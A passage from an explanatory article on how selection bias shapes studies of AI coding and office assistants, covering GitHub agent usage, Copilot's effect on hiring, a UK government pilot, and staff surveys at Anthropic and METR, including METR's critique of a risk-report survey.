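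A second analysis compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. Differences between engineers can't explain this, but the weeks themselves may have differed. Someone with a lot of code to write will probably use the agent more that week and merge more with or without it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as an association.

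The same study found a gain of about 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The lack of random assignment is a more basic problem. Certain divisions and individuals got Claude Code first, so the gap may partly reflect what those engineers were working on.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses a better reason for some companies to start before others, the timing of their contract reviews. It covers 5,414 multinational companies that already managed their code on GitHub when GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers all have to approve new software, and this is easiest when they are already meeting to review an existing contract. The companies had set their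 review schedules before Copilot existed. One year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

Simple comparisons would have misled in both directions. Companies that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring more than other companies before its launch, so comparing the two groups would tend to make Copilot look good for hiring. Comparing hiring before and after the launch would make it look bad, because hiring was falling everywhere. Among companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

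Raymond and Dillon use the review dates to estimate that, at companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, it cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. They found no meaningful change in departures or in the total number of technical staff.

The estimate would be wrong if contract reviews affected hiring in some other way, for instance because companies review contracts when cutting budgets. But reviews before the launch made no difference to technical hiring, and reviews after it made no difference to the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants. The result leaves out companies that bought Copilot without waiting for a review and companies that no review would have persuaded. Those that didn't wait are the closest equivalent to early-access partners, and such companies can be unusual. *How Organizations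 Use AI* (2026) reports that the first American public companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger and more highly valued than average.

### A government pilot that included people who hadn't volunteered

Government pilots often rely on volunteers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged that self-nomination had caused some selection bias in its trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The British Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a more careful approach. The department had 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the department.

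The department could therefore check whether volunteers were happier with the tool, and it found no statistically significant difference. Overall, 72% of the people who returned a diary of their use were satisfied, and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied.

Selection also affected who filled in the diaries, which weakens the comparison between volunteers and randomly chosen staff. Of the 300 diaries the department had to analyse, only 18%, or about 54, came from the randomly chosen staff. Roughly one in five of those staff completed a diary, compared with more than one in three of the volunteers. People who fill in a diary about a tool they never asked for are probably keener on it than those who ignore the request. With only about 54 diaries from the randomly chosen staff, the department could also have missed a real difference between the two groups.

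The time savings depend on people's estimates of how long a task would have taken without Copilot. For data analysis, the average saving was two hours per task, but it fell to 0.6 hours after the department adjusted for output that nobody used and tasks people did only because they had Copilot. When researchers watched people do a data-analysis task, those with Copilot took about 25 minutes and those without it about 21, and the Copilot users' work was less accurate. Each group had only five or six people across all the observed tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about the diaries.

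The department did not find robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive, but it had collected little data on that question. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to include reluctant users than about how Copilot helps them.

### Asking staff at AI companies

AI companies' employees can use the newest models long before anyone else, which makes them an attractive group to survey. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported being 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, which makes it hard to know what to compare that work with.

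From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big AI companies, how AI affected their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, which METR considers more important, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. Nobody in a survey like this works without AI for comparison, so the answers depend on what people imagine they would have achieved without it.

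Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more aware than others of how much people overestimate the benefit, or they may have overreacted to METR's earlier findings. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

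Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues from this that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Either way, the figure compares Anthropic only with its own past, not with a similar company that went without AI.

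Not all staff surveys are likely to exaggerate a model's abilities. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and in that case it was convenient for the company to find that the model was not very capable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's flaws. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

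Five of the 16 people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a no.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to follow up with people who seemed to have misunderstood the question, but it checked only the answers that implied more risk. It would have missed people who misread the question in the other direction. The wording may have added to this bias, because a label on the key table referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

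METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and months of public use since the model's release. It recommended that future surveys let respondents choose a probability below 1%.

### Results that should not be averaged

The table puts the main results side by side. Each one answers a different question, even where the units look the same.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Selection that remains |
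|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time per task | 19% longer with AI | 16 developers on projects they knew well |
| METR's second trial | Time per task | 4% or 18% shorter, depending on the group | The keenest developers and some of the best tasks for AI are missing |
| Cui and colleagues | Weekly pull requests | 26% more | Three companies that shared their data |
| Dillon and colleagues | Time on email | 1.3 hours less per week | Willing companies, which chose the workers |
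| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests | 24% more | Engineers who started in the first week |
| Raymond and Dillon | Quarterly technical hiring | 29% lower | Companies that adopted because of a contract review |
| Department for Business and Trade | Satisfaction | 72% satisfied | People who returned a diary |

The similarity between the 26% and the 24% is probably a coincidence rather than a replication, and an average of the two would not describe either group. The 26% is the effect of 2022–23 autocompletion on people who accepted an invitation. The 24% is the effect of 2026 agents on the quickest volunteers at one company, who already had the older kind of assistant.

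Selection also pushed the results in different directions. It probably made AI look less useful in METR's second trial, while ordinary comparisons may have overstated its usefulness at Accenture and understated it at Microsoft, so no standard discount could correct all three. Cui and colleagues and Raymond and Dillon could detect the problem because they had the data for both an ordinary comparison and a fair one, based on a lottery or a review schedule.

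None of these lotteries tested a model released in 2026, and METR's experience suggests that such lotteries will become harder to run as people grow more attached to AI. Studies based on contract reviews avoid this difficulty because nobody has to give up a tool they already use. Raymond and Dillon note that AI companies also sell new products and upgrades through scheduled reviews of existing contracts, so researchers could use the same method to study newer models. They would need the AI companies to share contract dates and records of who adopted what.
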